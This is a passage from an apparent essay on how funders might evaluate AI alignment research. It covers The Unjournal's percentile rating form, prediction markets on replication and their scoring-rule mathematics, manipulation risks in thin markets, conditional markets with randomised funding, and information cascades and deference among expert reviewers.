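An organiser could also measure the carry-over directly. If 30 experts answered 15 seed questions and 15 agenda questions that resolve within three years, the organiser could later correlate their calibration scores on the two sets. With 30 people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the study would detect strong carry-over but could miss a modest amount. It would cost little more than the panels, and funders would learn whether the seed questions were worth including.

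### The Unjournal's rating form

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research, mostly in economics and social science, and publishes their evaluations. On its form, evaluators give something between a conference score and a forecast. A funder could adapt the form for alignment research and get answers without waiting years.

The Unjournal's *Guidelines for evaluators* ask for ratings on seven criteria: an overall assessment, the strength of the evidence for the claims, methods, advancing knowledge and practice, clarity of reasoning, openness, and relevance to global priorities. Each rating is a percentile, which gives "good" a more definite meaning than a score out of ten. A 70 for methods means the paper's methods are better than those in 70 per cent of the serious research in the same area that the evaluator has come across in the last three years. Evaluators also give a 90 per cent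 credible interval.

Two further questions use a scale of journal quality from 0 to 5. Evaluators say where the paper should be published on merit alone, and predict where it will be published. Anyone can check the prediction, so it can serve as a seed question, although it tests knowledge of journals. Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025), in *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, plan to use these predictions to compare AI and human evaluators, and note that where a paper is published is not the same as its true quality.

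By October 2025, The Unjournal had 95 evaluations of 49 papers. It measured agreement among evaluators with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.54 for methods and 0.52 for the overall assessment, but only 0.19 for advancing knowledge and practice, the criterion closest to what a funder wants to know about an agenda. In the four papers on catastrophic risk and forecasting, alpha for the overall assessment was 0.22, though four papers are too few to draw much of a conclusion from.

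The credible intervals can be used to check whether evaluators knew how uncertain they were. One evaluator's 90 per cent interval contained the other's best estimate 64.5 per cent of the time for the overall assessment and 50.6 per cent of the time for advancing knowledge. If both evaluators were well calibrated, and their errors were independent, equally large and followed a bell curve, this would happen about 75 per cent of the time, rather than 90, because both estimates contain error. On those assumptions, the intervals should have been about 1.3 times as wide for the overall assessment and 1.7 times as wide for advancing knowledge. Evaluators may have been overconfident, or may have had different ideas of what it means to advance knowledge. In either case, a reader who took their intervals literally would be too sure of the paper's rank.

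In *Why these guidelines/metrics?*, The Unjournal accepts that some evaluators may be poorly calibrated and that it might need to correct for this. It can't yet correct for individual evaluators, because most have evaluated only one or two papers. A funder that used the same ten or fifteen evaluators every year could make individual corrections, especially if each also answered some seed questions.

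The form has had little use on AI safety and apparently none on technical alignment. The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) lists five related evaluations, on subjects such as economic growth, governance and forecasts of existential risk, and asks whether the organisation should take on technical safety research. For a paper like the interpretability one, the form should work much as it does in economics, because an evaluator will have read dozens of similar papers in three years. An agenda is harder to place, because someone who has seriously studied only five comparable agendas can't distinguish the 70th percentile from the 75th, and two evaluators may not have studied the same five. A funder could partly solve this by giving every evaluator the same list of ten past agendas and asking where the new one ranks among them.

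## Can a prediction market score a paper or an agenda?

Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who did well on seed questions. In a prediction market, traders who are often right earn more money to bet, so they gain influence without anyone having to choose the weights.

### How a price becomes a probability

A contract might pay $1 if another team reproduces the interpretability paper's main result by the end of 2027, and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the chance is 70 per cent expects the contract to return 70 cents, so they will buy it at 60 cents and sell it at 80. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it. If the price settles at 65 cents, it can be read as a probability of roughly 65 per cent. The reading is approximate because people who bet more move the price more. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility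 of scientific research*, consider this reading reasonably robust when traders start with equal sums and make fairly small bets.

On an ordinary exchange, every buyer needs a seller. If only five people follow a question, someone with useful information may find nobody to trade with. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003), the economist Robin Hanson proposed an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell. The logarithmic version, which Hanson (2007) analysed further in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, uses the formula

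C = b·ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b))

where qᵢ is the number of contracts the program has sold on outcome i, and b controls how hard the price is to move. Traders pay the amount by which their purchase raises C. The price of outcome i is exp(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum of the same term for all outcomes, so the prices always add up to 1.

Suppose the outcomes are "yes" and "no", b is 100 and each contract pays one unit. Before anyone trades, both prices are 0.5 and C is 100 × ln 2, or about 69.3. To raise "yes" to 0.6, a trader has to buy 100 × ln 1.5 contracts, or about 40.5. C rises to 100 × ln 2.5, or about 91.6, so the trader pays the difference, about 22.3 units.

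If the answer is yes, the trader gains 18.2 units, and if it is no, the trader loses the 22.3. Someone who believes the probability is 60 per cent therefore expects to gain 0.6 × 18.2 − 0.4 × 22.3, or about 2 units. Buying more or fewer contracts would lower that expected gain, so traders do best by moving the price to the probability they believe is correct.

A sponsor covers the program's losses, which are largest when traders push the price of the correct answer almost to 1. With b at 100, the sponsor loses at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69 units. A smaller b lowers the sponsor's maximum loss but makes the price easier to move. With b at 10, moving the price from 50 to 60 per cent costs a trader only 2.2 units.

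### Betting on replications

Dreber and colleagues tested an idea from Hanson's earlier paper, "Could Gambling Save Science?". They opened markets on whether 44 studies from three leading psychology journals would hold up when other researchers repeated them. About 45 people traded in each of two rounds, in 2012 and 2014, with $100 each. By publication, 41 replications had finished and 16 had succeeded. In 29 of the 41 cases, or 71 per cent, the final price was above 50 per cent for a replication that succeeded or below it for one that failed.

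The traders had also given probabilities in a survey before the markets opened. The average answer was right for 23 of 40 studies (58 per cent). Giving more weight to people who rated their own expertise highly reduced this to 20 of 40, no better than chance.

Camerer and colleagues did the same for 18 economics experiments in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016). In 2018 they covered 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018) called the bettors "very accurate". Gordon, Viganola and colleagues pooled these three projects with a fourth, Many Labs 2, in *Predicting replicability* (2021).

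| Project | Findings | Replicated | Markets right | Surveys right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 40 | 15 | 28 (70%) | 23 (58%) |
| Economics, 2016 | 18 | 11 | 11 (61%) | 11 (61%) |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 11 | 18 (75%) | 16 (67%) |
| *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 21 | 13 | 18 (86%) | 18 (86%) |
| All | 103 | 50 | 75 (73%) | 68 (66%) |

Source: Gordon and colleagues, who left out one psychology study without survey data.

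The economics markets did no better than someone who predicted that every experiment would replicate. Traders were also too optimistic across all four projects. The average final price was 63 per cent, but only 49 per cent of the findings replicated. The critique *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) points out that traders were right about 28 of the 31 findings they expected to fail, but only 47 of the 72 they expected to replicate. Low prices were therefore more reliable than high ones. Some of the failed replications may have been too small to detect a real effect, which would make traders look more overoptimistic than they were.

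The difference between 73 and 66 per cent could easily be due to chance. Gordon and colleagues found a clearer advantage for markets when they measured how far each forecast was from the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. The average error was 0.384 for the markets and 0.423 for the surveys. But much of this advantage arose because the markets' forecasts were closer to 0 or 1. When Gordon and colleagues treated each survey answer as a yes-or-no vote and used the percentage of yes votes as the forecast, the surveys' error fell to 0.39. The traders had also filled in the survey first, so they may have improved partly by thinking about the studies a second time.

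A simple rule based on the original p-value did as well as the markets. Findings with a p-value of 0.005 or lower replicated about 74 per cent of the time, and the others 28 per cent. These figures imply that someone who expected success only for the first group would have predicted 75 of the 103 findings correctly, the same number as the markets. The traders may still have had information that the p-value doesn't capture, since the two methods could have been right about different findings. But a theorem has no p-value and many alignment papers report none, so traders in alignment markets would often lack this clue.

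The markets at least reduced error quickly. On average, 65 per cent of the eventual reduction came in the first hour of trading and 90 per cent within a week.

More recent results are slightly weaker. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covered well-known studies in social psychology and decision making. Market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.43 and survey averages at 0.26, compared with 0.58 and 0.56 in the pooled data. The intervals around both new figures are wide because the sample was only 28 studies.

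### SCORE's 3,000 papers

The largest test was part of SCORE, a research programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. One of its teams, Replication Markets, planned to forecast whether 3,000 claims would replicate. In its call for traders, *Help forecast study replication in this social science*, the team offered over $100,000 in prizes and said it thought it could beat 80 per cent accuracy.

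Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, report that the prediction market reached 73 per cent. The repliCATS groups, which judged the same papers by discussion, reached 68 per cent. In comparisons between a paper that replicated and one that did not, both methods gave the replicated paper the higher forecast about 76 per cent of the time. That figure was 94 per cent in the smaller repliCATS test described earlier. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives success rates of 76 and 78 per cent for the two methods, but it uses the metric most favourable to each.

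Only 37 high-powered replications were available to check the forecasts, about one for every 80 papers. With so few, the 95 per cent interval for the markets' accuracy runs from roughly 57 to 85 per cent, so the test can't show which method is better. The forecasts about COVID-19 preprints described earlier, which Marcoci and colleagues published in full in 2025, also came from SCORE. Even fewer replications were available to check those.

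### Betting on the LessWrong Review

Traders already bet play money on alignment posts. When a LessWrong post reaches 100 karma, the site's voting score, a bot opens a market on the prediction market site Manifold about whether the post will finish in the top fifty of that year's Review. According to *The LessWrong team was selling dollars for 86 cents*, a post by a trader in these markets, 364 posts from 2024 had reached 100 karma. The bot starts every market at 14 per cent because that is roughly fifty out of 364.

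Many markets never move from their starting price of 14 per cent. The trader found one still at that price for an obituary of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, which voters were unlikely to choose as one of the year's best posts. Betting against such a post costs 86 units of play money and returns 100 if the post misses the list. The trader advised others to look for markets with no traders, where nobody had thought about the question.

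Even the markets that move have few traders, so one person's opinion can look like the view of a crowd. Manifold's *Will "Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024" make the top fifty* stood at 24 per cent with apparently one trader. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a page that lists the bot's markets, shows others with five to nine traders.

Nobody seems to have published accuracy figures for these markets, although the 2024 markets have closed and anyone could calculate them. The Brier score would be a better measure than the percentage of correct predictions, since a trader who said "no" to every post would be right about 86 per cent of the time. Leaving every market at 14 per cent would give a Brier score of about 0.12, so the traders' prices improve on that base rate only if they score lower.

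Even if the market were perfectly accurate, traders would only have predicted a vote. The trader thought Apollo Research's 45 interpretability project ideas were a good post for the right reader, but that the post obviously wouldn't make the list. In the trader's experience, posts about specific developments in AI rarely do. A low price on such a post may be correct without being evidence against the research. Similarly, if voters mark down an essay because they dislike its author, traders who know this will sell, and the price will reflect that dislike.

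People have used similar markets to recommend reading. About a month before the results of an Effective Altruism Forum essay contest were announced, *Forum ranking system prototype* (2022) ranked the entries by the market's probability that each would come first or second. The ranking therefore reflected which entries traders expected the judges to like.

Markets on alignment results are much rarer. *Replication Markets* (2020) proposed markets for AI research in general, a field where researchers had failed to fully reproduce some published results. No one seems to have run a series of such markets on alignment papers.

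### What would the contract pay out on?

A contract on "this agenda reduces the risk from advanced AI" could never pay out properly. Years without a catastrophe wouldn't settle it, as explained earlier, and traders may not survive a catastrophe to be paid. Without an outcome that settles the contract, traders can profit only by guessing what later traders will pay, so the price would follow the agenda's popularity.

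A funder would have to choose something observable in its place. Replication is the obvious choice for the interpretability paper, but the result depends on how replication is defined. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) used thirteen ways of deciding whether a replication had succeeded, and the success rate ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. A contract on the same finding could therefore pay out under one definition and not under another.

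The usual definition of a successful replication requires only a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Suppose the paper found its pattern of activity in 90 per cent of deceptive answers and 50 per cent of honest ones. A new team tests 500 answers of each kind and finds 58 and 50 per cent. That difference is significant, so the contract pays out, although the pattern is almost useless for detecting deception. Separate contracts on ranges of the new difference, such as 0 to 10 points and 10 to 20 points, would be better. Researchers could also get high prices by publishing only claims that are bound to replicate, and no definition of success can prevent that.

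Testing whether a finding transfers to newer models is closer to what alignment needs, because a finding that holds only for today's models may not help with the dangerous ones. But such a test is easy to manipulate. The authors could pick a new model that closely resembles the old one, or a developer could train its model on the published examples. The contract should therefore include a rule, fixed before trading starts, for choosing the models, and the test should use unpublished examples. The contract also needs a rule for what happens if a new model gives too few deceptive answers to test, such as refunding all traders.

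Adoption by developers can be a sign that they found the work useful, but companies may also adopt a method because it is cheap or makes their models look safe. A company can also announce that it uses a method and then ignore the results. Outsiders might not be able to check, because a company can redact evidence from an outside review, as Anthropic did with METR's. A stricter contract would pay out only if two companies' public safety reports each describe a decision that the method changed, but this would exclude useful work that companies keep private.

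Of these substitutes, only a later expert panel could judge the theoretical agenda as a whole. *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations* (Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a market could predict panel grades in Britain's 2014 assessment of university research, in which expert panels graded each department. Sixteen chemists traded on the grades of chemistry departments. The market's predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the panel's scores, compared with 0.80 for a survey of the same chemists. When only the order of the departments was compared, the market did slightly better than the survey, at 0.83 against 0.80.

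So traders can predict a panel's verdict fairly well, but the departments' scores from the previous assessment, in 2008, correlated at 0.84 with the new ones. Looking up the old results would have worked about as well as running a market. Prices in an alignment market might likewise reflect panels' tendency to favour well-known groups and add little information about the work itself.

The assessment also shows how people can game a panel. Departments chose which staff to enter, and at least one entered fewer than half of those eligible. The more selective departments scored better than survey respondents had expected. Researchers could similarly show a panel only the best papers from their agenda, so the panel should see all of the agenda's work or a random sample of it.

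Panels are unreliable too. If traders had known only that one of the two NeurIPS committees reviewing a paper in 2021 had accepted it, the correct price of a contract on the other accepting it would have been about 49 per cent, regardless of the paper's quality.

### Few traders, some of them insiders

The chemistry market had a median of four traders per department, and two departments had none. Its errors were still smaller than the survey's, but partly because the program's starting prices happened to be close to weaker departments' scores. A market can therefore look accurate even when its traders contribute little.

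A thin market is also cheap to manipulate. In the Delphi example, the panel gave the theoretical agenda an 18 per cent chance of producing a working test by the end of 2028. Suppose a market's price is also 18 per cent, with b at 100 and contracts that pay £1. The agenda's authors could push the price to 40 per cent for about £31. If 18 per cent was right, they would lose only about £11 on average, a small loss if the higher price helps them win a £500,000 grant. Another trader could profit by selling until the price was back at 18 per cent, but only if they were watching the market. A comment on *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* makes the same point about Manifold, where one user who spends enough can have an outsized influence on a price.

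Long waits discourage traders from correcting such prices. A trader who pays 95 pence for a contract they are certain will pay £1 in two years expects to earn about 2.6 per cent a year, which may be less than a savings account pays. This matters less for the LessWrong Review, since traders can wait until just before the voting and have their play money back within months.

Some traders can also change the result. An author could bet "yes" and then persuade a friend to use the agenda's definition in a test, or bet "no" and refuse to share code. Dreber and colleagues did not let people bet on replications they were carrying out, and Chandrashekar and colleagues turned away a member of their replication team. The LessWrong Review markets seem much less strict about this. The trader who wrote about them gave their own post on the community survey as an example of a post to bet against.

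An alignment market should at least exclude the authors, the replication team and anyone who will decide how a contract pays out. In such a small field, that might remove many of the best-informed traders. The organiser could ask the excluded people for written forecasts before trading starts and publish those alongside the price.

### If we fund it, will it succeed?

A funder wants to know both whether an agenda will succeed and how much difference its money would make. A pair of conditional markets seems to measure that difference. One contract pays out if the agenda gets the grant and succeeds, and the other pays out if it succeeds without the grant. When the funder decides, the organiser cancels the contract whose condition was not met and refunds the traders. If the first price is 52 per cent and the second is 28 per cent, the grant appears to raise the chance of success by 24 percentage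 points.

But the same prices could appear even if the grants had no effect. Suppose half of all agendas are strong and succeed 60 per cent of the time, while the rest are weak and succeed 20 per cent of the time, with or without a grant. Traders can't tell which are which, but the funder's reviewers partly can, so the funder supports 80 per cent of the strong agendas and 20 per cent of the weak ones. Then 80 per cent of the funded agendas are strong, and the funded agendas succeed 52 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2). The unfunded ones succeed 28 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2). The traders have priced both contracts correctly, but the difference between the prices reflects the reviewers' knowledge of the agendas, and a funder that mistook it for the effect of a grant would waste its money.

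The remedy is to leave some decisions to chance. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues used random selection for a related purpose in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They let 162 social scientists trade on 41 experiments and promised to replicate the 12 with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random from the other 17. Without the random pair, traders would have had no reason to bet on experiments they expected to finish in the middle. Each of the 17 had only a 2 in 17 chance of selection, so they multiplied the payoffs on the selected pair by 8.5 to compensate. Ten of the top 12 replicated (83 per cent), compared with four of the bottom 12 (33 per cent).

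Prices in a replication market don't have to separate cause from correlation, because repeating an experiment doesn't change whether its finding is true, but prices that depend on a grant do. Suppose a funder has 40 agendas near its funding line and opens two markets on each, one for how the agenda will turn out if funded and one for how it will turn out if not. The funder promises to draw ten agendas by lot, five to fund and five to turn down, and the organiser cancels the contracts on the other 30. Because the lot decides who gets the money, traders can't infer anything about an agenda's quality from whether it is funded. The difference between an agenda's two prices is therefore the traders' estimate of what the grant would achieve.

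Each of the 80 contracts would have a one in eight chance of counting, so the organiser would multiply gains and losses by eight to keep traders interested. With b at 100 and contracts that pay £1, the ten that counted could cost the sponsor at most 10 × 69.3 × 8, or about £5,500, which is little compared with the grants. Finding enough traders for 80 markets would be harder, since the chemistry market attracted only 16 people.

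## How does deference between experts distort a score?

A trader in a prediction market can see the current price and may trust it instead of reading the paper. A reviewer who sees a colleague's score, or a funder who hears that another funder said no, can do the same. In a deference cascade, later judges follow earlier ones and stop adding information of their own, so twenty matching verdicts may reflect only two people's opinions.

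### How a cascade starts

The standard model comes from the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. It assumes that people are diligent and willing to disagree. Suppose several judges must decide whether to fund an agenda that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each judge reads it alone and forms an impression that has a 70 per cent chance of being right. They then announce their verdicts in turn, and each judge hears the earlier verdicts but not the impressions behind them.

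1. Ann goes first and follows her impression.
2. Bob can work out Ann's impression from her verdict. If his own agrees, he repeats her verdict. If it doesn't, the two impressions cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If Ann and Bob disagreed, Carol learns nothing on balance and follows her own impression, as Ann did. If both said yes, Carol knows that Ann's impression was favourable and that Bob's probably was too. Together these outweigh her own, so she says yes whatever she thinks of the agenda.
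4. Dan knows that Carol would have said yes in any case, so her verdict tells him nothing. He has the same evidence from others as she had, and also says yes. So does everyone after him.

If the agenda is good, the chance that Ann and Bob both say yes is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2), or 0.595. The chance that both say no is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2), or 0.195. Otherwise they split, and the process starts again with the next two judges. The chance that the line eventually locks into the wrong verdict is therefore

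0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195) ≈ 0.25

One judge would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, and a long line of judges who each see the earlier verdicts would do only slightly better. If eleven judges voted independently and the majority won, they would be wrong about 8 per cent of the time. Judges in a line also soon begin to follow the earlier verdicts whatever their own view, 79 per cent of the time after two judges and 96 per cent after four.

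A panel that hears its most respected member first may lose more accuracy from the others' deference than it gains from that member's skill. Suppose Ann speaks first, then Bob, then Carol and the rest. If Ann is right 71 per cent of the time and everyone else 70 per cent, and they all know this, Bob will always follow Ann and the line of judges will be wrong 29 per cent of the time. If Ann is right only 69 per cent of the time, Bob will trust his own impression over hers, which gives Carol two impressions to learn from, and the line will be wrong only about 20 per cent of the time.

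Rejections can build up in the same way. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a journal referee who leans towards rejecting a paper after learning that another journal turned it down. A third referee who hears of both rejections leans further. An alignment researcher who applies to several funders could have the same problem if the funders share their assessments.

Cascades are also fragile because they rest on little evidence. A public result slightly less informative than one judge's impression is enough to make the next judge use their own impression again. One failed replication could therefore reasonably overturn the apparent agreement of twenty experts.

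### Do real judges behave like this?

The model lets judges answer only yes or no, which hides most of what each one knows. Suppose they give probabilities instead. Ann says 70 per cent, and Bob, who agrees with her, says 84. Carol has an unfavourable impression and says 70. She would have said 93 if her impression had been favourable, so Dan can see that she had doubts. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof that judges generally converge on the right choice when they can choose from a continuous range. This is a good reason to ask reviewers for probabilities, although real reviewers tend to round them.

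People in laboratory versions of the game also follow others less than the model predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 experiments, with 2,813 participants according to *The Wisdom Of Others*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. The average participant went against their own information only when the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1. After two yes verdicts, the odds that Carol's impression is wrong are only about 1.3 to 1, so the average participant in her place would have stuck with their own impression, and the next judge would have learned something from it.

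Weizsäcker concluded that people lost money by following others too rarely, though Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) dispute the method behind that conclusion in a comment on the paper. The game also left out career concerns, which may lead a junior researcher to defer to a senior one they depend on for references and grants.

### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

Judges' errors can be related even if nobody copies anyone, because they have read the same papers or learned from the same people. Let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors. If the errors are equally large, averaging n judges reduces the error variance only as much as averaging this many independent judges would:

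n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent judges. Adding ninety more raises this only to 1.98, because the limit is 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Reducing ρ to 0.1 would make the original ten equivalent to about 5.3. A funder with a panel like this should look for judges who make different mistakes before adding more judges.

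ρ is hard to estimate because it is the correlation between judges' errors, and nobody can calculate an error without knowing the right answer. Agreement between scores doesn't reveal ρ, because judges can share a mistake. An organiser could estimate ρ directly from forecasts that resolve, such as whether a study will replicate. Nobody seems to have done so for a panel of alignment researchers.

### What reviewers do when they see other scores

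In *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019) studied reviews for ACL 2018, a computational linguistics conference. Reviewers could revise their scores after reading the authors' replies and one another's reviews. Of 3,870 scores, 3,377 stayed the same, 245 went up and 248 went down.

Gao and colleagues then tried to predict which reviewers would change their scores. The best predictor was the gap between a reviewer's score and the average of the other reviewers' scores. On a measure of predictive success that runs from 0 to 1, a program that used only the scores reached 0.53, and one that used only features of the authors' replies reached 0.34. Predicting "no change" every time would have reached 0.30. They concluded that reviewers have a conformity bias, but the data can't show whether reviewers were conforming or learning, because a reviewer whose score is far from the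 others' is also the most likely to have missed something the other reviewers mentioned.

*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between ICLR reviewers fell by 9 to 10 per cent after authors replied. Many of the changes came within an hour of the reviews' release, when few authors could have written a proper answer, so some reviewers may have been responding to one another instead. But ICLR reviewers nearly always revise upwards, as noted earlier, and more of the changes would probably be downward if reviewers were simply moving towards one another. In *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023), reviewers revised only 2.8 per cent of 3,089 reviews that authors had left unanswered. Authors may not bother to defend hopeless papers, so this doesn't show how much replies matter,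 but seeing colleagues' reviews was evidently not enough to make most reviewers change their own.

#### A trial with invented scores

An experiment can separate learning from conformity more cleanly by showing reviewers scores that contain no information. *Social Influence among Experts*, by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 277 medical school faculty reviewed 47 short research proposals in a real competition. After scoring a proposal from 1 to 8, most reviewers saw an invented range of scores, presented as coming from other, anonymous reviewers. The range was entirely above or entirely below the reviewer's own score.

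Reviewers who were shown invented scores changed their own in 47 per cent of cases, usually by one point and almost always towards the invented scores. A control group that could revise but saw no other scores changed none of its 30 reviews. The organisers based the awards on the original scores, so the experiment didn't affect who won.

The reviewers may have been reasonable to defer. They believed that several competent people disagreed with them, and a single reviewer's score is unreliable enough that moving towards the others would usually make sense. Deferring also leaves the average unchanged if every reviewer moves the same fraction of the way towards it.

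But the most highly cited tenth of reviewers were about 25 percentage points less likely to change a score than the less cited half, and women were about 13 points more likely to than men. The highly cited reviewers' original scores were no closer than anyone else's to the average of the other real reviewers' scores, so there was no sign that they had earned the extra influence. If others gave way in a discussion and the highly cited reviewers didn't, the final average would drift towards their view.

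Reviewers also lowered 64 per cent of very high scores but raised only 24 per cent of very low ones. Suppose an unusual agenda scores 8, 8 and 2, and a conventional one scores 6, 6 and 6. Both average 6. If the reviewers then see one another's scores, and the two enthusiasts lower theirs to 7 while the critic stays at 2, the unusual agenda's average falls to 5.3, below the conventional one's, although nobody has found a new fault in it.

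#### Does it matter who speaks first?

Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested this on 1,544 papers at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. The papers seemed borderline and had mixed reviews. The researchers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion for a random half of the papers, and the least favourable reviewer to open it for the rest. The other reviewers didn't know about the experiment.

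The requests worked fairly well. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers who opened the discussions had given an average score of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. If the first speaker swayed the others, the first group should have had a higher acceptance rate. The conference accepted 21 per cent of the papers in the first group and 25 per cent in the second, a difference that was not significant. The 95 per cent interval for the effect on the first group's acceptance rate runs from 8 percentage points lower to 1 point higher. Because some reviewers ignored the request, the effect of actually having a favourable opener could be about twice as large as the measured one, but even then the interval would allow a benefit of only about 2 points.

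Yet reviewers converged in both groups, and the spread of scores fell by about a fifth. This fits with what Gao and colleagues found, because reviewers can move towards one another without following the first speaker. If three reviewers start at 2, 4 and 6 and end at 3, 4 and 5, they have converged on the average, whoever spoke first. At ICML the average score barely moved in either group. Huang also reads the result as mutual adjustment, and warns that a statistical model can wrongly treat the resulting agreement as information about the paper's quality.

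The trial doesn't refute the cascade model either. All the reviewers had submitted a score before the discussion and could read all the other reviews, so the first speaker had little new to tell them. In the cascade model, Carol hears two verdicts before she commits to one of her own. The ICML result is therefore reassuring about panels that collect private answers first, but not about meetings where people make up their minds as they listen.

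Convergence may still make people too confident. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a study of hospital care in which discussion made two reviewers agree more with each other but no more with reviewers from other pairs. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw others' answers to simple factual questions grew more confident in their shared answer, although it was often less accurate than the average of independent answers.

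### Do alignment researchers defer too much?

Many alignment researchers and their funders belong to, or overlap with, effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. *Deference Culture in EA* (Joey, 2022) describes the movement as having "a pretty strong deference culture". Joey based this on personal experience of often talking to highly involved people who relied on others' views about which cause or career to choose, without having looked into the question. Joey thought the deference partly came from the movement's roots in charity evaluation, where donors do best by trusting a full-time research team.

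Others have had different experiences. One commenter had noticed deference mainly among students and recent graduates who wanted jobs at the movement's organisations. Another thought academics and environmentalists deferred considerably more, and users of LessWrong slightly less. These are impressions too, and nobody seems to have surveyed how often alignment researchers adopt the opinion of a senior colleague or funder.

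Public grant records contain a few clear cases of deference. Habryka (on the Turner grant) and Becker (on Lyptus) both acknowledged that other people's opinions had influenced them, which helps readers avoid counting the same opinion twice. But people who explain their decisions this carefully probably aren't typical, so these cases don't show how common deference is.

Most of the writing on deference is argument. In *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), a LessWrong user accepts that people have to rely on others, since nobody can study every important question, but warns that deference causes information cascades and correlated failures, and can make a question look settled when hardly anyone has examined it. *Dangers of deference*, another LessWrong post, encourages readers to keep using other people's arguments and information but "to think as though thinking matters".

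The case for deference is strongest when one person clearly knows more. Suppose a senior researcher judges agendas correctly 80 per cent of the time and everyone else is right 60 per cent of the time. If the others judge independently, a majority vote of eleven of them would be right only about 75 per cent of the time, and it would take 17 to match the senior researcher. A funder with a panel of five would do better to ask the senior researcher and ignore the rest. But if the others were each right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote of eleven would be right 92 per cent of the time, and following the senior researcher instead would be a mistake.

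The argument therefore depends on how much better the senior researcher is and whether anyone can tell. Nobody has the track records to answer this for research agendas, and the workshops with 123 specialists suggest that reputation is a poor substitute. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that people tend to judge whether someone deferred too much by whether they like the resulting decision. A researcher who thinks the field's favourite agenda is mistaken will think its supporters are just following others, while the supporters will think the sceptic should listen to people who know more.

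There is also a conflict between what helps one person and what helps the group. A new grantmaker who copies the best available judge will probably make better decisions this year, but adds nothing to what the other grantmakers know.

### What reduces the damage?

Asking judges for private first answers is the best-supported remedy. In the cascade model, judges who answer in turn and see earlier answers settle on the wrong one 25 per cent of the time, while a vote of eleven judges who answer privately is wrong 8 per cent of the time. Organisers can hold a discussion afterwards, as in the IDEA protocol, and treat a large shift without new evidence as a warning. However, private answers can't undo earlier deference. If all the judges read the same influential post last year, their first answers will share its mistakes.

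That is the problem a second remedy is meant to solve. Some forecasters and effective altruists distinguish **one's own impression** from one's overall belief, which also takes other people's views into account. Suppose five researchers are asked about an agenda's chance of success:

| Researcher | Own impression | Overall belief |
|---|---|---|
| Senior researcher | 80% | 80% |
| B | 30% | 65% |
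| C | 40% | 70% |
| D | 40% | 70% |
| E | 50% | 75% |
| Average | 48% | 72% |

In this invented example, a funder who sees only the last column will think five people roughly agree, when four of them were unconvinced until they heard the senior researcher's view. The funder should average the first column, giving the senior researcher's score extra weight if there is good reason to. Each researcher can still act on their own score in the last column.

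Nobody seems to have tested whether people can keep their own impressions separate from views they took from others. At least one writer doubts that they can for long, and someone who has believed a colleague's conclusion for years may no longer remember where it came from. Judges can probably do this best with new research, where they can write down an impression before they hear anyone else's.

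**Hiding names** only partly reduces deference. The medical reviewers in the trial with invented scores didn't know who the others were, and nearly half of them changed their scores anyway. Anonymity removes the pressure to please a particular person, which matters in a field where that person may decide on a reviewer's next grant, but it doesn't remove the influence of seeing another score. **Hiding the scores** should work better. Gao and colleagues suggest letting reviewers see the authors' reply but not one another's reviews, while the area chair sees everything. A reviewer who has missed an error in a proof then won't learn about it from a colleague, but an organiser could avoid this by passing on specific factual points without the scores. Forum voting, by contrast, usually shows readers a post's running total before they vote.

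Finally, organisers can ask for **evidence as well as a verdict**. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares judges who decide in turn and see only earlier verdicts with judges who also see the private information behind those verdicts. The second group eventually settles on the right answer. Suppose Ann and Bob had favourable impressions and the next three judges had unfavourable ones. If they announce only verdicts, all five say yes. If each also explains what they found, the fifth judge sees that the evidence is three to two against and says no.

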